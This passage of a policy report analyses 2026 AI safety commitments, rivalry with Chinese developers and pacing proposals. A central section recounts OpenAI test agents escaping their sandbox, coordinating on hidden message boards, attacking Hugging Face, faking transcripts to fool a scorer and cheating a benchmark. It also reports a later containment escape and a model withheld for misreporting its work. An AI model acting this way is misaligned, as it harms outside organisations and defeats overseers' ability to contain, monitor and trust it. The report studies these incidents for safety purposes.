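| What rivals' conduct does | A rival's unguarded high-risk release may lower the safeguards OpenAI requires | Affects how much some mitigations achieve, with no stated consequence for Google | Decides whether Anthropic is obliged to delay |
| What it replaced | Limits with no exception for rivals | A warning that adoption might depend on others | A promise to pause, with a narrower exception |

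OpenAI's entry may not last, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing thresholds when it named Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking.

### How much did DeepSeek cause?

The clauses name neither DeepSeek nor China. OpenAI refers to "another frontier AI developer", Google to "all relevant organizations" and Anthropic to "competitors". A company may have a rival in mind without wanting to name it, so the dates and the companies' stated reasons are better evidence than the wording.

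Anthropic made allowances for reckless rivals before R1. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it said it might substantially loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it added a footnote saying it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic now describes the old policy as applying "without regard" to what others did, which slightly oversimplifies it. A discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong centered on whether earlier commitments of this type already had "escape clauses".

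Anthropic gave mostly commercial and political reasons for the 2026 rewrite. In a statement to Business Insider, cited by Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Those competitors include Chinese companies, but also OpenAI and Google, whose models were closer to Anthropic's.

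Google published its conditional sentence fifteen days after R1 appeared. That was enough time to add it in response to R1, but Google also faced a deadline, because the Seoul signatories had promised frameworks before the Paris summit. The timing fits the deadline at least as well as it fits a reaction to DeepSeek.

OpenAI's clause came three months after R1, which makes it more plausible that DeepSeek influenced it. But R1 itself could not have triggered the clause, because it was roughly equal to o1, which OpenAI had rated only "medium" risk, below the level the clause covers. If DeepSeek was the reason for the clause, OpenAI was thinking of DeepSeek's future models.

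Washington was also already changing direction when DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI that same day, as the Republican platform had promised the previous summer. The idea of an AI race is older. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it through the Biden years, when the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly in the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance.

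DeepSeek's clearest effects have been on openness and the timing of releases. On the day Nvidia's shares fell, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised R1 and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later, he said on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. In August 2025 the company published its first open-weight language models since 2019. DeepSeek probably also contributed to the administration's enthusiasm for American open models in its July plan, since R1 had just shown how quickly a free Chinese model could spread.

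R1 therefore gave people who already opposed restraint a vivid example, and pushed OpenAI to release more and sooner. There is only weak evidence that R1 caused developers to add clauses making their safety commitments depend on what rivals do.

### The employees' statement

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is a short statement from 1,171 employees of the competing companies. They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that development, so that the companies could slow down together.

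The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment work at Google. None of them promised to slow anything down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune that the people he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but want the option of slowing later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

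The statement's signatories accepted much of the argument against restraint, writing that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They drew the opposite conclusion from Trump's and asked for a way to slow down jointly. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. If every company privately wants to slow down but believes the others don't, they all keep going. A public list of names can correct that belief, but not about Chinese developers, who were not on the list.

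Nolan attributes the alarm largely to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which OpenAI had disclosed shortly before. Anthropic had also reported in June that its Claude models were writing most of the code it added to its own software. Both developments involved American companies' own models and made the danger from those models harder to dismiss.

By then the US administration, though it resisted a general slowdown, had held back particular American models it thought dangerous. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

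### Amodei's three steps

In a policy essay that June, Amodei warned that governments' first actions on AI were at least a year behind the technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. Eight months earlier, he had called a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable".

Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was the fear that more capable models would repeat the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers), potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

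He also said he had not supported the pause proposed in a 2023 open letter because models at that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying them to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he believed that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, a delay is valuable only if companies use it for alignment research.

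His plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
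3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei's proposal involves China only at the last step. He thought companies could pace themselves without giving up the American lead, so they could start without an agreement with China. The limits on progress come in the second step, where rivals would accept them together, so no company would have to bear the whole burden of slowing down.

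Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed his call for a slowdown. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement between the major companies, but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. The politicians objected within days. Competitors also had nothing to lose by supporting a joint slowdown until somebody set the terms.

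OpenAI had started to describe its own work in similar language. In August it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, about tighter security for its research systems, more monitoring of its models' written reasoning and more alignment research. In a later policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it said pacing should combine collective action by the companies with government measures that change their incentives and make monitoring easier.

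More specific proposals followed in November. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki suggested perplexity as the shared measure for such limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. A common number would let companies compare models without arguing over which dangerous skills to test. But a limit on perplexity alone could miss improvements like R1's. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 to solve problems, and that sort of training can make a model much more capable without making it much better at predicting text.

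On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want companies to agree on the limits and have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Altman and Brockman also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems.

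### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have gone furthest with the first of Amodei's three steps. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported Anthropic's commitment on the day Amodei made it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR had begun work with access similar to employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

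OpenAI followed in mid-November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams cannot make binding promises about their precautions, so a careful leader has to assume that its rival will cut corners. Evaluators who can see a company's work could make such promises believable. They can also report on models that a company uses internally and never sells, which outsiders otherwise cannot test. But the companies invited METR and the other evaluators in, and can presumably end their access. Neither announcement gives American companies a view into a Chinese developer, so for now the evaluators help only Western companies coordinate.

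### Anthropic's first delays

Amodei published a sequel on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law built on five principles:

- requirements for companies to assess risks;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance;
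- pacing of the frontier as a whole.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and did not want compliance with the federal law to shield companies from lawsuits. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He also summarised Amodei's answer to the objection about China, which was that the United States has other ways to slow China down, including export controls on chips, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei still rejected a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

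The essay also announced steps that Anthropic had taken alone. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly to gain time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up.

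As a further, experimental measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. If each generation takes eight weeks to build, the wait makes the cycle a quarter longer, but if AI cut the building time to two weeks, it would double the cycle. A fixed delay therefore slows development only a little at today's pace and more as self-improvement speeds up, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it.

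He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits six weeks is more likely to lose customers to OpenAI or Google than to lose first place to a Chinese developer, so in this case fear of domestic rivals is a stronger commercial reason against restraint than fear of China.

Amodei argues that caution can also help a company compete. When recruits choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's standards are still far too low, and that by racing for the lead it encourages others to race too. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

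Anthropic announced that it had delayed a model nine months after it decided to drop its promise to pause. Its conduct had become more cautious even though its written commitments had weakened. The policy's appendix on competitors did not clearly require the delay, and Anthropic can end it at any time. The policy's web page, updated on 2 December, still listed the July version as current (Anthropic, 2026). The company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

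## Does making one's own models safer reduce risk whatever rivals do?

A developer that makes its own model safer removes some danger even if no other developer does the same, because a misaligned model can do harm without help from a rival's model and whether or not its developer has won a race. This argument is weaker for misuse, and such safety work does not reduce the danger from other developers' models.

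The best-documented case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. AI agents that OpenAI was testing carried out the attack, though nobody had asked them to.

### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent receives a piece of software with a known vulnerability and must use that vulnerability to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they need. OpenAI meant to keep every agent in a sandbox, a virtual computer with no access to the internet or to other agents.

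The sandboxes had one opening, a package store called Artifactory that OpenAI hosted and agents could use to install software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an agent in training left a note there on 12 May asking others for a missing file. Two weeks later an agent used Artifactory to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July did not understand its significance. They rebuilt Artifactory, which happened to wipe the agents' messages. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

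- **10 July:** An agent came across valid credentials for Hugging Face accounts that anyone could see online, and shared them with the other agents.
- **11 July:** Agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers leak secrets, and then ran their own commands on those servers.
- **12 July:** They spread across several of the company's server clusters and collected more credentials.
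- **13 July:** Hugging Face cut off their access. Agents turned back to OpenAI's own network.
- **19 July:** They gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. A security alert finally led OpenAI to investigate.
- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed its involvement, five days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public.

Hugging Face was the main victim. The agents obtained limited private data, took full control of one server and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for later attacks. The attack also harmed OpenAI's own research systems, though the company reports no effect on its customers' data. Amodei notes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but warns against dismissing the attack for that reason.

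### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spend six days on its premises examining the evidence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

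The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had impossible tasks, because the vulnerability they had to use did not let anyone in. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags anyway. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper, which led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have handed in their flags and passed.

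Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and joined in anyway. OpenAI describes one that reasoned it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. A few others refused and left. But more than 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in.

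The investigators also found at least 96 transcripts, out of roughly 1,300, in which agents had faked the record by appearing to run one command while running another. All the examples were small, and the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the automated scorer rather than people. Still, developers rely on such records to find out what a model has done.

OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine. They could not assess how well its safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and the investigators admitted that the editing was influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. These limits leave doubt about how common some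 behaviours were, but not about whether the attack happened or whose agents carried it out.

### Which precautions would have helped?

OpenAI already had safeguards that would probably have prevented the attack or caught it early, but it had not applied them to these tests. When it later gave the model the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI estimates that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is for the monitor OpenAI had by late August, after weeks of learning from the attack, so the July version might have done worse.

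OpenAI could have taken both precautions without its rivals' cooperation. Monitoring its own tests would probably have protected Hugging Face, while DeepSeek and Alibaba signing the Seoul commitments would not have.

The case also shows why safety promises need to cover containment during tests and models that are never released. Developers often reduce safeguards during tests to see everything a model can do, so a promise to test for dangerous abilities can itself create danger unless the developer also contains the model. A promise that covers only released models would not have applied to this case. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release.

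Making models safer has proved harder than adding the missing safeguards. OpenAI tightened its security after July, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the upgrades were insufficient. On 20 September, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in internet address filtering, and the mechanism that should have stopped it failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

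Other organisations also learned that OpenAI's agents had visited them. Parrack lists a non-public Australian portal for Medicare statistics, a parks app in New South Wales and a German software wiki that agents took over and used as a message board. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents.

The problem extends beyond OpenAI. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic and argues that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

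### Illustration: two independent risks

Simple arithmetic shows how much worse a rival would have to behave to cancel the benefit of safety work. The percentages here are invented, since nobody can measure these risks precisely.

Suppose one Western and one Chinese developer each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a failure at one doesn't change the chance of a failure at the other. The chance that both avoid catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the total risk is 19%.

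If each developer starts with a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe and the Western developer halves its own to 5%, the chance that both avoid one rises from 81% to 85.5% (0.95 × 0.9). The total risk falls from 19% to 14.5%, though the Chinese developer has changed nothing. The gain disappears only if the Chinese developer responds to Western caution by letting its own risk rise by almost half, to about 14.7%, since 0.95 × 0.853 is 81%. A rival might take less care if it saw a chance to catch up, but it isn't obvious that a Western company creates that chance when it starts monitoring its internal tests.

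The assumption of independence favours this argument. Developers use similar training methods, so the same hidden flaw might cause both to fail. In the extreme case, the Western developer fails only when the Chinese one would fail too. The total risk is then 10% both before and after the Western improvement, and the safety work reduces it only if the Chinese developer copies that work.

### Illustration: only the leader's model matters

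Some dangers might come only from the most capable model in the world. Safety work could then do harm if it made Western developers lose their lead to a more dangerous Chinese model.

Suppose a Western developer has an 80% chance of leading, and that a Western leader has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a Chinese leader has a 20% chance. The total risk is 0.8 × 10% plus 0.2 × 20%, which is 12%. Halving the Western risk lowers the total to 8% if the chance of a Western lead stays at 80%. If safety work slows the Western developer, some of that reduction is lost, but the total stays below 12% as long as the chance of a Western lead is above about 53%.

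The answer depends on how much the safety work achieves and how bad a Chinese lead would be.

| Western risk after safety work | Risk if China leads | Total risk before | Total risk after, with no loss of lead | Work pays unless the chance of a Western lead falls below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 12% | 8% | 53% |
| 9% | 20% | 12% | 11.2% | 73% |
| 5% | 100% | 28% | 24% | 76% |

A precaution that only cuts the risk from 10% to 9% is not worth a large loss of speed. In the bottom row, a Chinese lead counts as a catastrophe in itself, which is roughly Bessent's view. Even then, halving the Western risk is worthwhile if it lowers the West's chance of leading by no more than about four percentage points. If a Chinese leader were no more dangerous than a Western one before the safety work, that work could not increase the total risk, even if it made the West lose its lead.

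The two illustrations apply to different dangers. The Hugging Face attack fits the independent-risks picture better, because an unreleased model did the damage without its developer having won anything. The leader-only picture fits a danger such as a model that could overpower every defence, including those run by other AI systems. People who say that safety work helps China usually have the second picture in mind, and they need to argue that the work causes enough delay to matter.

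### Misuse can move to another model

When only some developers take precautions, misuse can shift to other developers' models, but misalignment doesn't. OpenAI can train its agents to stay within their instructions without making Alibaba's Qwen any more likely to misbehave, whereas a criminal who is refused help with an attack by OpenAI's model can download another that will provide it.

Attackers already have such alternatives. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Its blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), concerns software that lets AI agents carry out attacks, much of it built for testing an organisation's own defences. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that attackers combine this software with "cheap,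 capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell on access to models that run on someone else's servers.

This is good evidence that one company's refusals cannot stop AI-assisted hacking. It doesn't show how many attackers first tried a well-guarded model, or which countries' models they used. The mention of resellers suggests that some attackers still want access to hosted models. A Western company can look for resold accounts and close them, but it cannot shut off a copy of an open model on an attacker's computer.

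The NCSC added that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. Safeguards on the best model make little difference to ordinary attacks like these, because a cheaper model is good enough.

The leading model's safeguards matter more when it can do something that no freely available model can. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it limited the model's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A criminal couldn't get the same help by downloading another model. Such a restriction protects people roughly until other developers catch up, which gives defenders time to repair their software. OpenAI expects open models to reach abilities comparable to those of the Hugging Face attackers "soon".

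Safeguards can indirectly increase the risk from other developers' models if they make a company's own model more expensive or more annoying to use, because customers may switch to a competitor whose model misbehaves more often. The safer models then do a smaller share of the world's work. How much this matters depends partly on how strong the safeguards on Chinese open-weight models are.

### One unsafe developer may be enough

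A careful developer may account for only a small share of the risk of the worst accidents. If any developer in the world accidentally released the kind of internet-wide swarm that Amodei fears, the safety of everyone else's models would not undo the damage.

The benefit of acting alone also shrinks as more developers reach the frontier. If ten developers each pose an independent 10% risk, the total risk is about 65%. If one of them halves its own risk, the total falls only to about 63%. That small reduction is a strong reason to want Chinese developers, and careless American ones, to take precautions too. The careful developer still has reason to keep its own precautions, since dropping them would raise the total again.

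A leading developer also has a disproportionate influence on the danger, because each new dangerous ability is likely to appear in its models first. In the months before others catch up, all the risk of accidents involving that ability comes from the leader's models, so only the leader's precautions can reduce it.

Safer models can also be better at resisting harmful instructions from other people's agents. OpenAI found that its agents often accepted goals from one another without question, as the one that obeyed "GO" did, and it is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions. This training should make an agent less likely to join a misaligned swarm released by another company, although nobody has yet shown that it works against a persistent swarm.

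### What do safety measures cost in speed?

Safety problems can delay a developer's work considerably, as OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused part of its training after the Hugging Face attack. The pause applied to the latest models meant for release and covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. On 26 August OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company wrote of "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

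A month later OpenAI paused training again. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again. The announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. In one case they found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and posted it elsewhere online.

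On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But tests showed that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, also gives the model's failure to stay within the scope of a task as a reason for the cancellation.

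The cancellation delayed OpenAI only briefly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on the next model in the series, came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation and two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have appeared. OpenAI had said it expected its later models to be more capable, so customers waited longer but probably got a better model.

Parrack argues that developers could save time by being more careful from the start. He estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A more careful company might finish as soon as one that rushes and has to stop. If so, the first premise of the argument about China, that restraint slows developers down, would be wrong for at least some safety measures.

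The events partly support him. Both training pauses and the cancellation followed the discovery that models were misbehaving, but the extra testing before the launch of GPT-6 Astra was a precaution. Misaligned agents also wasted resources directly. Their activity knocked out Artifactory for several days in July, and they spent days attacking Hugging Face without improving their test scores. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping, which should save compute as well as prevent attacks.

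But Parrack assumes that extra care would have prevented the setbacks. OpenAI spent weeks improving its security after July, and a model still escaped in September. Parrack also assumes that a developer stops when something goes wrong. One that ignored the warnings would avoid the pauses, at least until its models did enough damage to drive away customers or provoke a government. The pauses therefore show that an unsafe model sets back a company that takes safety seriously, but they are weaker evidence that it would set back other companies.

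The case is strongest for safety measures that take the fewest resources. Monitoring internal tests requires compute and some engineering time, but it doesn't require a company to withhold any model. A company gives up more when it holds back a model after a failed safety test, as OpenAI did in September. The objection that Chinese developers remain outside such commitments applies to that decision in a way that it doesn't apply to monitoring.

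### Does published safety research help rivals too?

A developer can sometimes make its rivals' models safer without their cooperation. After agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory, OpenAI reported it to JFrog, which makes the software. Once JFrog repairs such a flaw, every company that installs the update, wherever it is based, has a stronger barrier around its own agents.

Published research could work the same way. OpenAI and the investigators described how the agents communicated and which kinds of monitoring would have caught them, and any developer can read those accounts for free. In the illustration with two independent risks, suppose the Western developer halves its own risk and its published methods also cut the Chinese developer's risk from 10% to 8%. The total risk then falls to 12.6%, instead of 14.5% with the Western improvement alone.

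A rival still has to be willing and able to use the research. Monitoring the reasoning of thousands of agents takes compute that a company short of chips may prefer to use for something else. OpenAI also kept some details secret to protect its intellectual property, and let the investigators publish only thirty word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning.

Publishing a safety method can also help a rival commercially. A method that stops agents from cheating or straying from their task makes them more useful to customers, so sharing it may narrow the leader's advantage. That is a drawback for anyone worried about a Chinese lead, though a more reliable Chinese model is also less likely to attack somebody.

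Publishing some details of safeguards could make models harder to control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had studied ExploitGym's published paper and code to work out how the scorer might catch them. A developer that describes a safeguard in full may teach future models how to get around it.

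## Would slowing down let Chinese developers overtake?

A delay of a few weeks would not let Chinese developers overtake, because by most measures their best models are three to seven months behind the best American ones. A long halt might let them overtake. For delays in between, the outcome depends mostly on how much Chinese progress relies on American work and on whether the United States keeps its much larger supply of AI chips.

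### How far behind are Chinese models?

The newest general estimate puts open-weight models about three months behind closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the two using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI. The first publicly available closed model to score as high was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out at the start of September 2026, so Kimi was 93 days behind on 3 December.

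A gap calculated this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, so people can make it look smaller or larger by choosing which date to quote. It was only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights. Moonshot had already released the model in October without its weights, so it needed no more than two months to match Fable 5.1.

Chinese models are further behind at hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on an index of cybersecurity tests kept by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. In October 2026 the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, which scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and its GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, so GLM-5.3 was about as good as the best American models had been that spring. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn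 that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models by having them attack simulated computer networks. In July 2026 it estimated a gap of 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an American model from June, and concluded that the gap had broadly held.

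The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked with AISI in July to test the previous model, Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one of the tests, ExploitBench, which gives a model a known vulnerability and measures whether it can build a complete attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). By Raschka's method, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind in general ability when its weights came out. The gap in test scores can't be converted into months, because nobody can tell from the scores alone whether Moonshot needed one more training run or a year to close it.

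These figures differ partly because they measure different skills and partly because of timing. Epoch AI made its cybersecurity comparison before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. For general ability, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average gap of about four months on Epoch AI's main index. Mozilla also estimated a gap of 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. At the current rate of progress, a gap of that size means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones can.

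Benchmarks may also make Chinese models look closer to Western ones than they are in everyday work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks taken from its own staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart report that closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those.

It is also unclear whether the gap is shrinking. In June 2026, Dborin (2026) fitted a line to two years of scores on one popular index and found that the gap would reach zero on the date in his title, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. Raschka's 93-day gap, from a different index by the same company, is for that same day. Dborin did not trust the line himself, and when he repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks, the average gap stayed flat at just under five months.

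The choice of tests matters because old ones become too easy. Once both sides answer nearly every question correctly, the gap on that test disappears even if one side is far better at harder work. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* deals with this by judging each period's models on tests from the same period.

### What unreleased models do to the figures

Outsiders can only compare models they can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose an American company finishes a model two months before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases an equally capable model three months after that release, as soon as it is finished. The public gap is three months, but the Chinese company finished its model five months after the American company did.

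Chinese developers have unreleased models too. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec said in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that the real gap could be "smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". Anthropic observed in May that Chinese companies were starting to keep their best models proprietary, so comparisons of open-weight models are a poorer guide to what those companies can do.

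American restraint will further distort public measures of the gap between American and Chinese models. While Anthropic withholds its new advanced models from general release, Chinese models can appear to catch up even if Anthropic's research continues at full speed. A company that slows its research, however, gives up some of its real lead. Anyone who uses the public gap to judge whether a slowdown has gone too far needs to know whether the company has slowed its research or only withheld its models.

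### How long would catching up take?

Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and both sides have been moving at the same speed, as a steady gap would suggest. If Western developers then slowed to half speed, the gap would shrink by half a month each month. Chinese developers would catch up after 12 months.

That calculation assumes that Chinese developers would move at the same speed whatever Western developers did. But some of their progress comes from American work, through published research, distillation and theft. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less new work to copy and would slow down too.

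A simple formula includes this effect. Let *G* be the gap in months, *s* the Western speed as a fraction of full speed, and *d* the share of Chinese progress that depends on Western progress. Chinese speed is then (1 − *d*) + *d* × *s*, and the time until Chinese developers draw level is

*G* ÷ ((1 − *d*) × (1 − *s*)).

If half of Chinese progress depends on Western work and Western developers slow to half speed, Chinese developers slow to three-quarters speed. The six-month gap then shrinks by only a quarter of a month each month, so it takes 24 months to close.

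| Gap at the start | Western speed | Months to parity if Chinese progress is independent | Months to parity if half of it depends on Western progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Three-quarters | 12 | 24 |
| 3 months | Half | 6 | 12 |
| 3 months | Halt | 3 | 6 |
| 6 months | Three-quarters | 24 | 48 |
| 6 months | Half | 12 | 24 |
| 6 months | Halt | 6 | 12 |

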